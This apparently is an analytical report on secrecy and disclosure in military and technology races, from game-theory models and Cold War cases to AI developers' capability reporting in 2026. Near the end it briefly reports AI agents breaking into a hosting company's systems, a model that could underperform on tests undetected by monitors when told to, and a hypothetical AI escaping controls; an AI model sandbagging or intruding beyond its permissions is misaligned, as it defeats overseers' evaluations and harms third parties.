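So far, chance has determined competitors' strengths, but states can also create uncertainty by arming in secret. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain, going to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, the states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain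 why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

A game with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. State A secretly decides whether to arm, which lowers its payoff by 10, and state B then decides whether to make a demand. If B makes the demand, an unarmed A gives in and loses 50 to B, while an armed A fights, which lowers its payoff by another 20 and B's by 30. If B were sure that A was armed, it would make no demand, and A would do better not to arm. If B were sure that A was unarmed, it would make the demand, and A would do better to arm. In equilibrium, both states therefore act unpredictably. A arms five eighths of the time, B makes the demand a third of the time, and war breaks out in about 21 per cent of cases.

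Secrecy hurts A in this game. A loses an average of 16.7, but if B could see its weapons, A would arm openly, lose only 10 and avoid war. Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that leaders often have easy ways to prove their strength. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria.

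States sometimes keep a weapon secret because it may lose its value once a rival knows about it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long describe the trade-off between revealing a secret capability to influence a rival in peacetime and saving it for war. They expect a state to reveal it more readily if other capabilities could do the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it. By this reasoning, the capabilities a state reveals may be a poor guide to its best ones.

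Doubt can also protect a state that has no weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström consider a small power that can refuse inspections while a big power decides whether to attack it. Ambiguity is a substitute for weapons because it may deter an attack without them. In the game above, B makes no demand if it thinks there is more than a five-eighths chance that A is armed, so an unarmed state would be safe if B could not tell it apart from armed ones and enough of them were armed. Compulsory inspections would expose the unarmed state and give it a reason to arm. Ambiguity leaves the big power to decide without knowing whether the small power is armed, but the big power may still prefer it if it makes the small power less likely to acquire weapons.

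A state without weapons can hide that fact by refusing inspections only if armed states refuse them too. Armed states may refuse because proof of a forbidden weapon would bring sanctions, or because rivals would learn where to strike. Bluffing, as Nikita Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles, similarly depends on making a claim that a strong state might also make and that rivals cannot check.

### Evidence that gives away too much

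Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control treaties are rare because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it endangers the state. Suppose a state gains 10 if it breaks an arms limit unnoticed and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. To deter a violation, inspectors need at least a one-third chance of detecting it. If that requires visiting a third of the state's military sites, and its rival could launch a successful surprise attack after seeing a quarter of them, no acceptable inspection scheme exists. If the rival would have to see half the sites, inspectors could visit any share from a third up to just under half.

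Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. The problem makes a refusal to admit inspectors weak evidence of cheating, because a state keeping the agreement might refuse for the same reason.

Demonstrations can also leak methods. Fallout from a nuclear test, for example, may help a rival's scientists work out how the bomb was built. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, two bitter enemies who know that the leader is ahead by 0.6 face a disaster risk of 0.4. If a leak from the leader's demonstration raised the rival's capability by 0.3, the lead would halve and the risk would rise to 0.7.

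Fear of such leaks can stop unravelling at the top. In the earlier example, a state with a strength of 1, 2, 3 or 4 wants to look strong. If revealing a strength of 4 would expose a valuable method, and this would harm the state as much as appearing 3.5 points weaker, a state with that strength stays silent whatever its rival concludes. A state with a strength of 3 still shows its evidence. States with strengths of 1 and 2 now stay silent as well, because the rival cannot tell them from the strongest state and the average strength of silent states is 2.3.

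Some tests can prove a competitor's strength without revealing how it was achieved. A rival or an independent evaluator sets a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a very large number, and sees only the answer. Choosing the problem at the last moment prevents the competitor from preparing an answer. But such a test shows only that the competitor is at least as strong as its result, so it cannot reassure a rival that fears hidden strength.

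Inspectors can sometimes verify an object without learning its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this for nuclear warheads. Neutrons passing through a warhead would normally produce an image of its interior, so the state that owns the warhead first loads the detectors with the negative of that image. A genuine warhead then produces a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design. The inspectors choose at random which loaded detectors to use with which object. A state that prepared a false negative to match a fake warhead would have at least a 50 per cent chance of being caught in one trial, and at least a 97 per cent chance over five. The method confirms that an object is a warhead of the declared kind, but it cannot show whether the state has more warheads hidden elsewhere.

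### Reports that someone may have falsified

A competitor could delegate reporting to an agency, but might then pressure it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender that announces in advance a rule for an agency's reports. The agency follows the rule with a known probability, χ. Otherwise, the sender sees the facts and chooses the message itself. The audience cannot tell which has happened. At χ = 1 the sender has full commitment, as in the ideal case of disclosure design, and at χ = 0 it has none.

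The warning system for two rivals shows how much interference a disclosure rule can survive. In that example, 60 per cent of races are close, and the rivals cut corners if they put the chance of a close race above 40 per cent. The best rule reports "not close" in 44 per cent of close races, which gives a disaster risk of 0.167. Now suppose someone overrides the agency in 20 per cent of cases and reports "not close" regardless of the truth. If the agency kept its original rule, 56 per cent of close races would be reported as "not close". After hearing that report, the rivals would put the chance of a close race at 45 per cent, so they would cut corners in every race.

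The designer can correct for this by making the official test more accurate. If the test misses only 31 per cent of close races, interference brings the total share missed back to 44 per cent, and the risk returns to 0.167. This correction works until χ falls to 5/9, when the official test has to detect every close race. Below that, no test can compensate for the interference, and the risk jumps to 0.50.

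Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such sudden collapses are possible whenever the sender's interests conflict with full disclosure, but rarely occur when the agency is almost fully independent. A designer can therefore usually tolerate a small risk of interference. But beliefs about the agency's independence matter as much as its actual independence. In the warning system, an honest agency would be useless if the rivals thought someone overrode it half the time.

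Less independence can even lead the audience to learn more. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a national leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on whether the economy is good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or 0, and initially thinks a good and a bad economy are equally likely.

| Bank's independence, χ | Leader's best official report | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
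|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct 75% of the time | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | Always correct | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | No useful report | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When the bank is fully independent, the leader chooses a vague report that never makes the firm certain of bad news. At χ = 2/3, the leader must let the bank report all bad news so that the firm still believes good news. By the same logic, a government whose inspectors have a doubtful reputation may need to let them publish more of their damaging findings than a government with trusted inspectors would.

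### Reassurance that leaks

Competitors can also try to reassure each other directly. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that meet repeatedly, each permanently normal or hostile. Hostile groups always fight, while normal groups prefer peace if they are confident enough of the other side. Each group's representative remembers only one earlier encounter and may have misread it. Before an encounter, one side can send the other a private reassurance, but must give something up to do so.

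Suppose a normal group gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, 0.5 if it attacks a peaceful opponent and −1 if it is attacked while peaceful. It will stay peaceful only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the other side will too. If a reassuring signal required very little sacrifice, hostile groups would copy it freely, and if it required too much, nobody would send it. Between these extremes, normal groups sometimes send the signal after an alarming encounter, and hostile groups copy them just often enough to leave the receiver at the two-thirds threshold.

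If sending the message lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 and the sender thinks the receiver is equally likely to be normal or hostile, a normal receiver who gets the message holds back 80 per cent of the time. Reassurance can therefore prevent a conflict. But a third of the messages come from hostile groups, so only about 53 per cent of messages to normal receivers lead to peace.

Frequent failures of reassurance matter if messages can leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov assume that a leak creates a public record of the reassurance and whether peace or conflict followed. If a success leaks, both groups can settle into permanent peace because each has shown that it is not hostile. A leaked failure can lead to permanent conflict, since each group expects the other to fight and so fights too. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges where audiences can unite around a single success, and private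 channels elsewhere.

They also claim that leaks make conflicts last longer, but their argument relies on cases in which sending the message requires little sacrifice and even a normal sender attacks afterwards. Their own two-thirds condition implies that a receiver in those cases should never hold back, so the proposed equilibrium does not hold. Even without those cases, a leaked failure could lead to permanent conflict, because normal groups that expect each other to fight have no reason to hold back, even if both would have preferred peace.

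## What historical races and experiments show

Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles is one of four historical cases to which Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model of races that depend partly on luck. They classify each case by whether the gap with the leader was small or large and whether capabilities were private or public, then judge how much risk the laggard took:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
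|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the public cases, a laggard rushes if it is close behind and gives up if it is far behind. In the private cases, a state that fears it is far behind rushes, while one whose rival's progress is hidden stays calm. The historical record supports parts of this pattern, but only the space race fits its place in the table reasonably well.

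### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In February 1959 Khrushchev greatly exaggerated when he claimed that it had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact that June, according to an internal history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection the agency published. The missile was too unwieldy to deploy widely, and the Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961.

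American agencies made a joint forecast in February 1960 and corrected it sharply in September 1961. The Air Force dissented both times. The later figures in this table come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast, 1960 | Air Force, 1960 | Joint estimate, 1961 | Air Force, 1961 | Actual number |
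|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

The analysts did have some evidence outside Soviet control. The National Security Archive (2020) notes that the early Soviet programme did not encrypt the data its missiles transmitted in flight. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but the agencies had counted only 25, so the panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. That still left plenty of room for error about how many missiles it would deploy.

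To correct the error, the agencies had to show that launchers were absent, which is much harder than finding them. Suppose 200 launchers stood in 25 groups of eight, scattered at random. If aircraft had photographed 5 per cent of the possible sites, the chance that they had missed every group would be 28 per cent. If they had photographed half the sites, it would be about one in 34 million. In 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range, but the Air Force could still argue that the launchers were somewhere else. From August 1960, satellites photographed far more of the country. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

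The agencies' interests help explain their disagreement. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961 had ranged from the Army and Navy's 50 missiles to the Air Force's 200. Bird and Bird link the services' estimates to their hopes for a larger share of the defence budget. President Eisenhower's opponents also used leaked estimates against him, and Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hostile hearing on the subject in January 1960. Khrushchev's claims were useful to all of them. It is therefore hard to say how much of the American reaction the bluff caused, especially since the real Soviet successes of 1957 would have caused alarm without it.

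The American build-up continued after the correction. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times the Soviet number, and over 1,000 by 1965. The number on launchers in 1965 was probably nearer 850, and it levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* claims that better estimates allowed policymakers to "shift gears", and they may have helped to limit the total. Gresham writes in a popular history that the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American ICBMs, proposed 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number eventually built. But a military command's initial request is weak evidence of what Congress would have funded without the correction.

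One reason to keep building was that the correction mostly concerned current Soviet forces. The September 1961 estimate still held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Missiles take years to build, so American planners were responding to that forecast more than to the four launchers that existed.

The Soviet Union also kept competing after the United States disclosed its lead, contrary to the prediction that a known wide gap discourages the laggard. In October 1961 the American deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear forces. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, a move many historians see partly as an attempt to make up for its lack of ICBMs. By about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

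The missile gap shows that a bluff can convince a rival without discouraging it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its capabilities. But its arsenal was small, and disclosing this would have exposed its weakness while Khrushchev was using his missiles to pressure the West over Berlin. The case also fits the model awkwardly. Competitors in the model know the true odds, whereas the United States only believed it was behind. And as the two sides came to compete over the number of weapons, the size of each arsenal was a poor guide to how carefully either side handled them.

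### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on the type of rocket it had tested as an ICBM that August. Emery-Xu and colleagues class the space race as public and the missile race as private, although much of the evidence for both came from the same rocket. The distinction makes sense because Sputnik's signal, which radio amateurs around the world could hear, proved that the rocket worked but did not show how many rockets or launchers the Soviet Union had.

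Before Sputnik's launch, each government knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and did not treat the American programme as urgent. Afterwards he gave priority to Vanguard, the navy's delayed satellite project, whose first launch attempt failed that December. The United States put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not mention that it went up on an army rocket instead of Vanguard. The army already had most of the hardware, so the quick response supports their view that the gap was small.

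Disclosure clearly accelerated this race, and the response spread well beyond satellites. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led to new science courses, financial aid for students and faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. From 1964 to 1966, NASA received more than 4 per cent of the US federal budget.

Sputnik accelerated the space race, but it is less clear that it did so by revealing a close contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Joslyn Barnhart, acknowledge that a spectacular launch also brings prestige. If Americans came to care about space because the world had applauded the Soviet Union, Sputnik raised the value of winning, which the Emery-Xu model holds fixed. The distinction matters for policy because announcing the same progress quietly, through a technical report to the rival government, would have revealed the gap without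 creating the same contest for prestige.

The evidence that the race became more dangerous is also thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that happened in 1986, long after the Moon landing. Two accidents in 1967 are more relevant, because both programmes were then under heavy pressure to meet deadlines. In January, a fire during a ground test of the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three American astronauts, and in April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed. But neither accident was a disaster that harmed all competitors, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

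### The wartime atomic bomb projects

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb, which is not in the table, as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to one pound, so nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when its bombs would be ready, and American scientists had begun to conceal their results. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was consuming 0.4 per cent of national income.

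Greater certainty could plausibly explain the change, but so could the war. Germany conquered most of western Europe in 1940, and the United States entered the war in December 1941. Both events made a German victory in the race more frightening, which in the model means higher enmity. The two causes cannot be separated in this case because certainty and enmity rose at about the same time.

Secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. The physicists' silence was evidence of capability because they had published openly before, whereas a laboratory that had never published could have kept quiet without revealing anything.

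American fears of a German bomb outlasted the German effort. By mid-1942, German officials had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept their project small. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

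As with the missile gap, good news about a rival came too late to stop a programme that already had money, staff and other purposes. By 1945 those purposes included ending the war with Japan and, for some officials, gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Einstein's regret was about the start of the project, when better information might have mattered more. (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he expressed it in a letter to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 magazine, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) But even with complete openness, he could not have learned in 1939 that Germany would fail, because the Germans did not know it themselves.

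### South Africa and the non-proliferation treaty

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. When it refused international inspections of its reactors, the United States banned nuclear fuel exports to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far the programme had advanced and so did not start their own.

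According to histories of the programme, all six South African nuclear weapons were simple fission devices, which worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The description of the first weapon, from 1979, as thermonuclear is therefore wrong. A thermonuclear weapon gets much of its power from fusion and is far harder to build, so the mistake makes the programme look much closer to those of the superpowers than it was.

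South Africa's nuclear secrecy was incomplete. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the test under Western pressure, so in this case disclosure led to restraint. South Africa also planned to disclose its weapons itself if it came under serious threat. It would first tell Western governments privately to get their help, and only later announce or test the weapons openly.

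South Africa is a poor example of a small gap. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads and no reason to race against a country with six. South Africa's neighbours had neither the money nor the industry for nuclear programmes, so they would probably not have started one whatever they knew. Secrecy may have spared South Africa harsher sanctions, but a race was unlikely even without it.

The fourth case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has similar problems. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states hold back because everyone knows they are far behind the nuclear powers. But the treaty also offers them help with civilian nuclear technology, some of them have the protection of a nuclear ally, and states that break the treaty risk sanctions or attack. Any of these could explain their restraint even if the gap were not public. Several nuclear powers, including Russia and China,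 also do not publish the size of their stockpiles.

Argentina and Brazil, two of the states that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention, each built a secret uranium enrichment plant, partly out of suspicion of the other. In the 1980s they began to open their nuclear facilities to each other, and in 1991 they created a joint inspection agency. They were fairly close in capability, so by the table they should have rushed once they could see each other's programmes, but they showed restraint as they opened up. However, both countries had recently replaced military rule with elected governments, and lower enmity may explain both the openness and the restraint.

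### What a few chosen cases can establish

Emery-Xu and colleagues present their four cases as illustrations, and four cases could not test the model even if all fitted. If information had no effect and every race were equally likely to be risky or safe, a researcher who considered three races for each of the table's four cells would have a 7/8 chance of finding at least one that fitted a given cell. The chance of filling the whole table would be (7/8)⁴, or 59 per cent. In a fair test, researchers would choose races without regard to how they turned out, and would classify the gap and the information before looking at the risk.

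A historical test of disclosure would also need a measure of risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues mostly judge risk by how fast a state moved or how much it built, although their model is about the chance of an accident. Research on larger samples does not fill this gap, because it compares arming with war and does not measure how disclosure affects safety. For example, a study by Susan Sample, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, found that most arms races are associated with a higher probability of conflict, except those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Historians also can study only the programmes they know about, and many records remain secret. According to the National Security Archive, most American records of early intelligence work on Soviet missiles were still classified in 2020.

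Even so, a well-documented case can refute a general rule. The missile gap refutes the rule that a state will stop racing once it learns that its rival is weaker than it feared. Cases can also reveal possibilities that the models leave out. For example, one launch can change both beliefs and prestige, and a military service can use a rival's boasts to seek more funding.

### An experiment on an AI race

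Experiments can remove some of these difficulties because researchers decide what participants know and can repeat the same race many times. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, 340 of the 471 people recruited online completed the task. Participants played in pairs, as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round a participant chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards.

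The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and the companies split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk of a setback, and one company's setback did not harm the other.

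This gave participants a strong reason to get slightly ahead. Against a rival that always chose Safe, a participant who also chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 units. Choosing Unsafe once would win the race and raise expected earnings to about 103 units with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, or 99 units with a maximum of 90 per cent.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe in about 56 per cent of rounds whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, even though winners who did so faced a setback risk of roughly 33 per cent in the first group and 51 per cent in the second. Participants in a third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of rounds. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did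 not predict their behaviour in the race either.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first choices (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, falling behind had no clear effect. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because participants got ahead by choosing Unsafe.

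A rival's behaviour predicted choices more clearly. In the same exploratory analysis, participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just done so. But this may partly reflect pairs in which both people were reckless. In the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for differences between pairs, the increase is about 33 per cent and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

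All participants in the experiment saw both companies' progress, previous choices, earnings and setback risk, so the results cannot show whether hiding any of this would have made them more careful. A simple extension would show rivals' progress to half of the pairs and hide it from the rest. If people rush because they see they are behind, hiding the gap should lead those behind to choose Safe more often. Adding a disaster that harms both companies would bring the experiment much closer to the theory.

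### Experiments that varied disclosure

Some laboratory experiments have varied what competitors learn. Feedback had no detectable effect on total spending in Goel and colleagues' contest, and confidentiality did not make peace more common in Casella and colleagues' mediation experiment.

Other experiments have tested the effect of telling competitors how many rivals they have. In one, published by Luke Boosey, Philip Brookins and Dmitry Ryvkin in 2020, participants first chose between entering a lottery contest and taking a fixed payment. The researchers varied the size of the payment and whether entrants learned how many others had entered. In theory, disclosure should not have changed total investment, and it did not when the payment was low and many people entered. When the payment was high and few entered, disclosure raised investment substantially, because people who knew they had only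 a few rivals spent far too much.

In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, the same economists (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) extend the theory to contests between teams. They assume that a team's performance equals its best member's effort and that the best-performing team always wins. In contests between individuals, telling entrants how many rivals there are and how much each values the prize lowers total effort, but in contests between teams, telling members only about their own teammates raises it. Members who lack this information may hold back in the hope that a teammate will do the work, but once they have it, the one who values the prize most knows that the team depends on him or her.

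Telling everyone about all the teams can raise or lower total effort. It raises effort if teams are large enough and enough of their members value the prize highly, because each team is then likely to have a very keen leader. This matters when several laboratories work on the same side of a national race, as the American army and navy did before Sputnik. A government that wanted to slow such a race would have to consider what its own laboratories know about each other as well as what its rival knows.

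These experiments show that people can respond to disclosure very differently from the players in a model. But none of the experiments let competitors trade safety for speed, so they don't show whether news of a close race makes people cut precautions.

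## Capability disclosure among AI developers

Anyone can test the models that AI developers have released, but only the developers' own staff and a few invited outsiders know what their newest models can do. In 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published evidence about models they had not yet released. Anthropic also let an outside organisation examine how fast the company was advancing.

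### Released models

Rivals can see that their released models are close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists scores from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means voters should prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model, with 1,424 points, should win 39 per cent of its comparisons with Anthropic's.

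These votes are weak evidence of whether a model can do research or break into computers. Harder tests exist, but the AI Index reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years become too easy within months. Once two models get full marks, the test can't show which is stronger.

Developers also publish a system card describing each major model's test results and safeguards. They can update the card after release. OpenAI (2026), for example, logs changes to the card for its GPT-6 Astra model, and on 22 September it added results from updated tests of whether the model behaves as intended. But a system card normally appears when the model does, so rivals learn from it where the developer stood some time ago.

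### Unreleased models

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* pointed out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic later gave such evidence to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic staff.

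METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The public system card for the Haiku 5.5 model had reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

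*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

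The public statement was very coarse, though it may have been true. A rival that took it to mean any value between 1 and 2, all equally likely, would have expected 1.5. Anthropic had some reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which read both versions, judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

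### Evaluators, regulators and governments

An outside evaluator can see more than the public can and publish its conclusions, but the value of its report depends on who controls the contents. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that hidden evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of this evidence. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

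Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of how fast the company is developing AI. An evaluator who is always present could notice a change of course much sooner than one who visits for eleven weeks.

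Some disclosures are compulsory. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation, and must report serious incidents involving its most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois.

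Confidential reports to a regulator cannot directly change a rival's beliefs, because the rival does not see them. The legal duty to report might still reassure the rival if it thinks the regulator would notice a dangerous project and intervene.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A government that used it would mainly give evidence about conduct, but could also reveal capability. For example, admitting that an AI system had escaped its controls and broken into a well-protected network would show that the system could do both.

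All these channels are partial revelations, but they differ in other ways:

| Channel | Who receives the evidence | Committed or discretionary | Timing | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Everyone | Discretionary | Usually at or after release | Capability |
| System cards | Everyone | Partly required by law | At release | Capability and safeguards |
| METR's assessment | METR in detail, everyone in part | Discretionary, with redactions | A week after METR's work ended | Capability and conduct |
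| Reports to regulators | Regulators | Required by law | From a day to about three months | Risk assessments and incidents |
| US–China channel | The other government | Depends on each government's cooperation | After an incident | Conduct |

### OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines this level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in 2023. A model reaches the level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

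On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

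Both statements were public and prompt, and OpenAI issued the August warning a day after reaching its conclusion. The framework had set the threshold for "Critical" in advance, which makes it harder to redefine the term to suit the result. But OpenAI described the warning as a voluntary step for transparency, so rivals could not assume that they would hear as quickly about the next model.

A rival could infer that Astra was above the threshold but not how far above. The perfect score likewise gives only a lower limit on its capability. Rivals also could not easily check the results for themselves, because OpenAI restricted access to the strongest capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

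The news meant different things to different rivals, depending on their own unreleased models. A company that had just built something similar would learn that it was level with OpenAI, and Emery and colleagues would predict haste. If its model was much weaker, it would learn that it was well behind, and they would predict less competition. An outsider who did not know a rival's internal models therefore could not tell whether the statement would speed it up or calm it.

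The statements were also evidence of danger, which could encourage restraint. In the numerical case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if Astra led two firms to raise their estimates of the effective hazard from 0.4 to 1.1, the only equilibrium would change from racing to pacing, even if the firms also learned that neither was ahead. This requires both firms to take the danger seriously and believe it threatens them. A firm that thought only OpenAI's customers or victims would suffer would have much less reason to stop.

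OpenAI also disclosed its conduct. It had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later. Firms need this kind of information in Fudenberg and Koh's models of restraint, but rivals had only OpenAI's word for it. The announcement of the restart was probably more credible than that of the pause, because a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would have a motive to invent a pause but not a restart.

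Two days after *Path to Astra*, OpenAI released the model with *Safety overview* (2026). When researchers instructed Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had not found it doing this without being told to, and in most tests it respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if models can hide their abilities, a low score is weaker evidence that a competitor is behind, even when the competitor reports it honestly.

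Whether any rival changed its pace because of these statements is not publicly known.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

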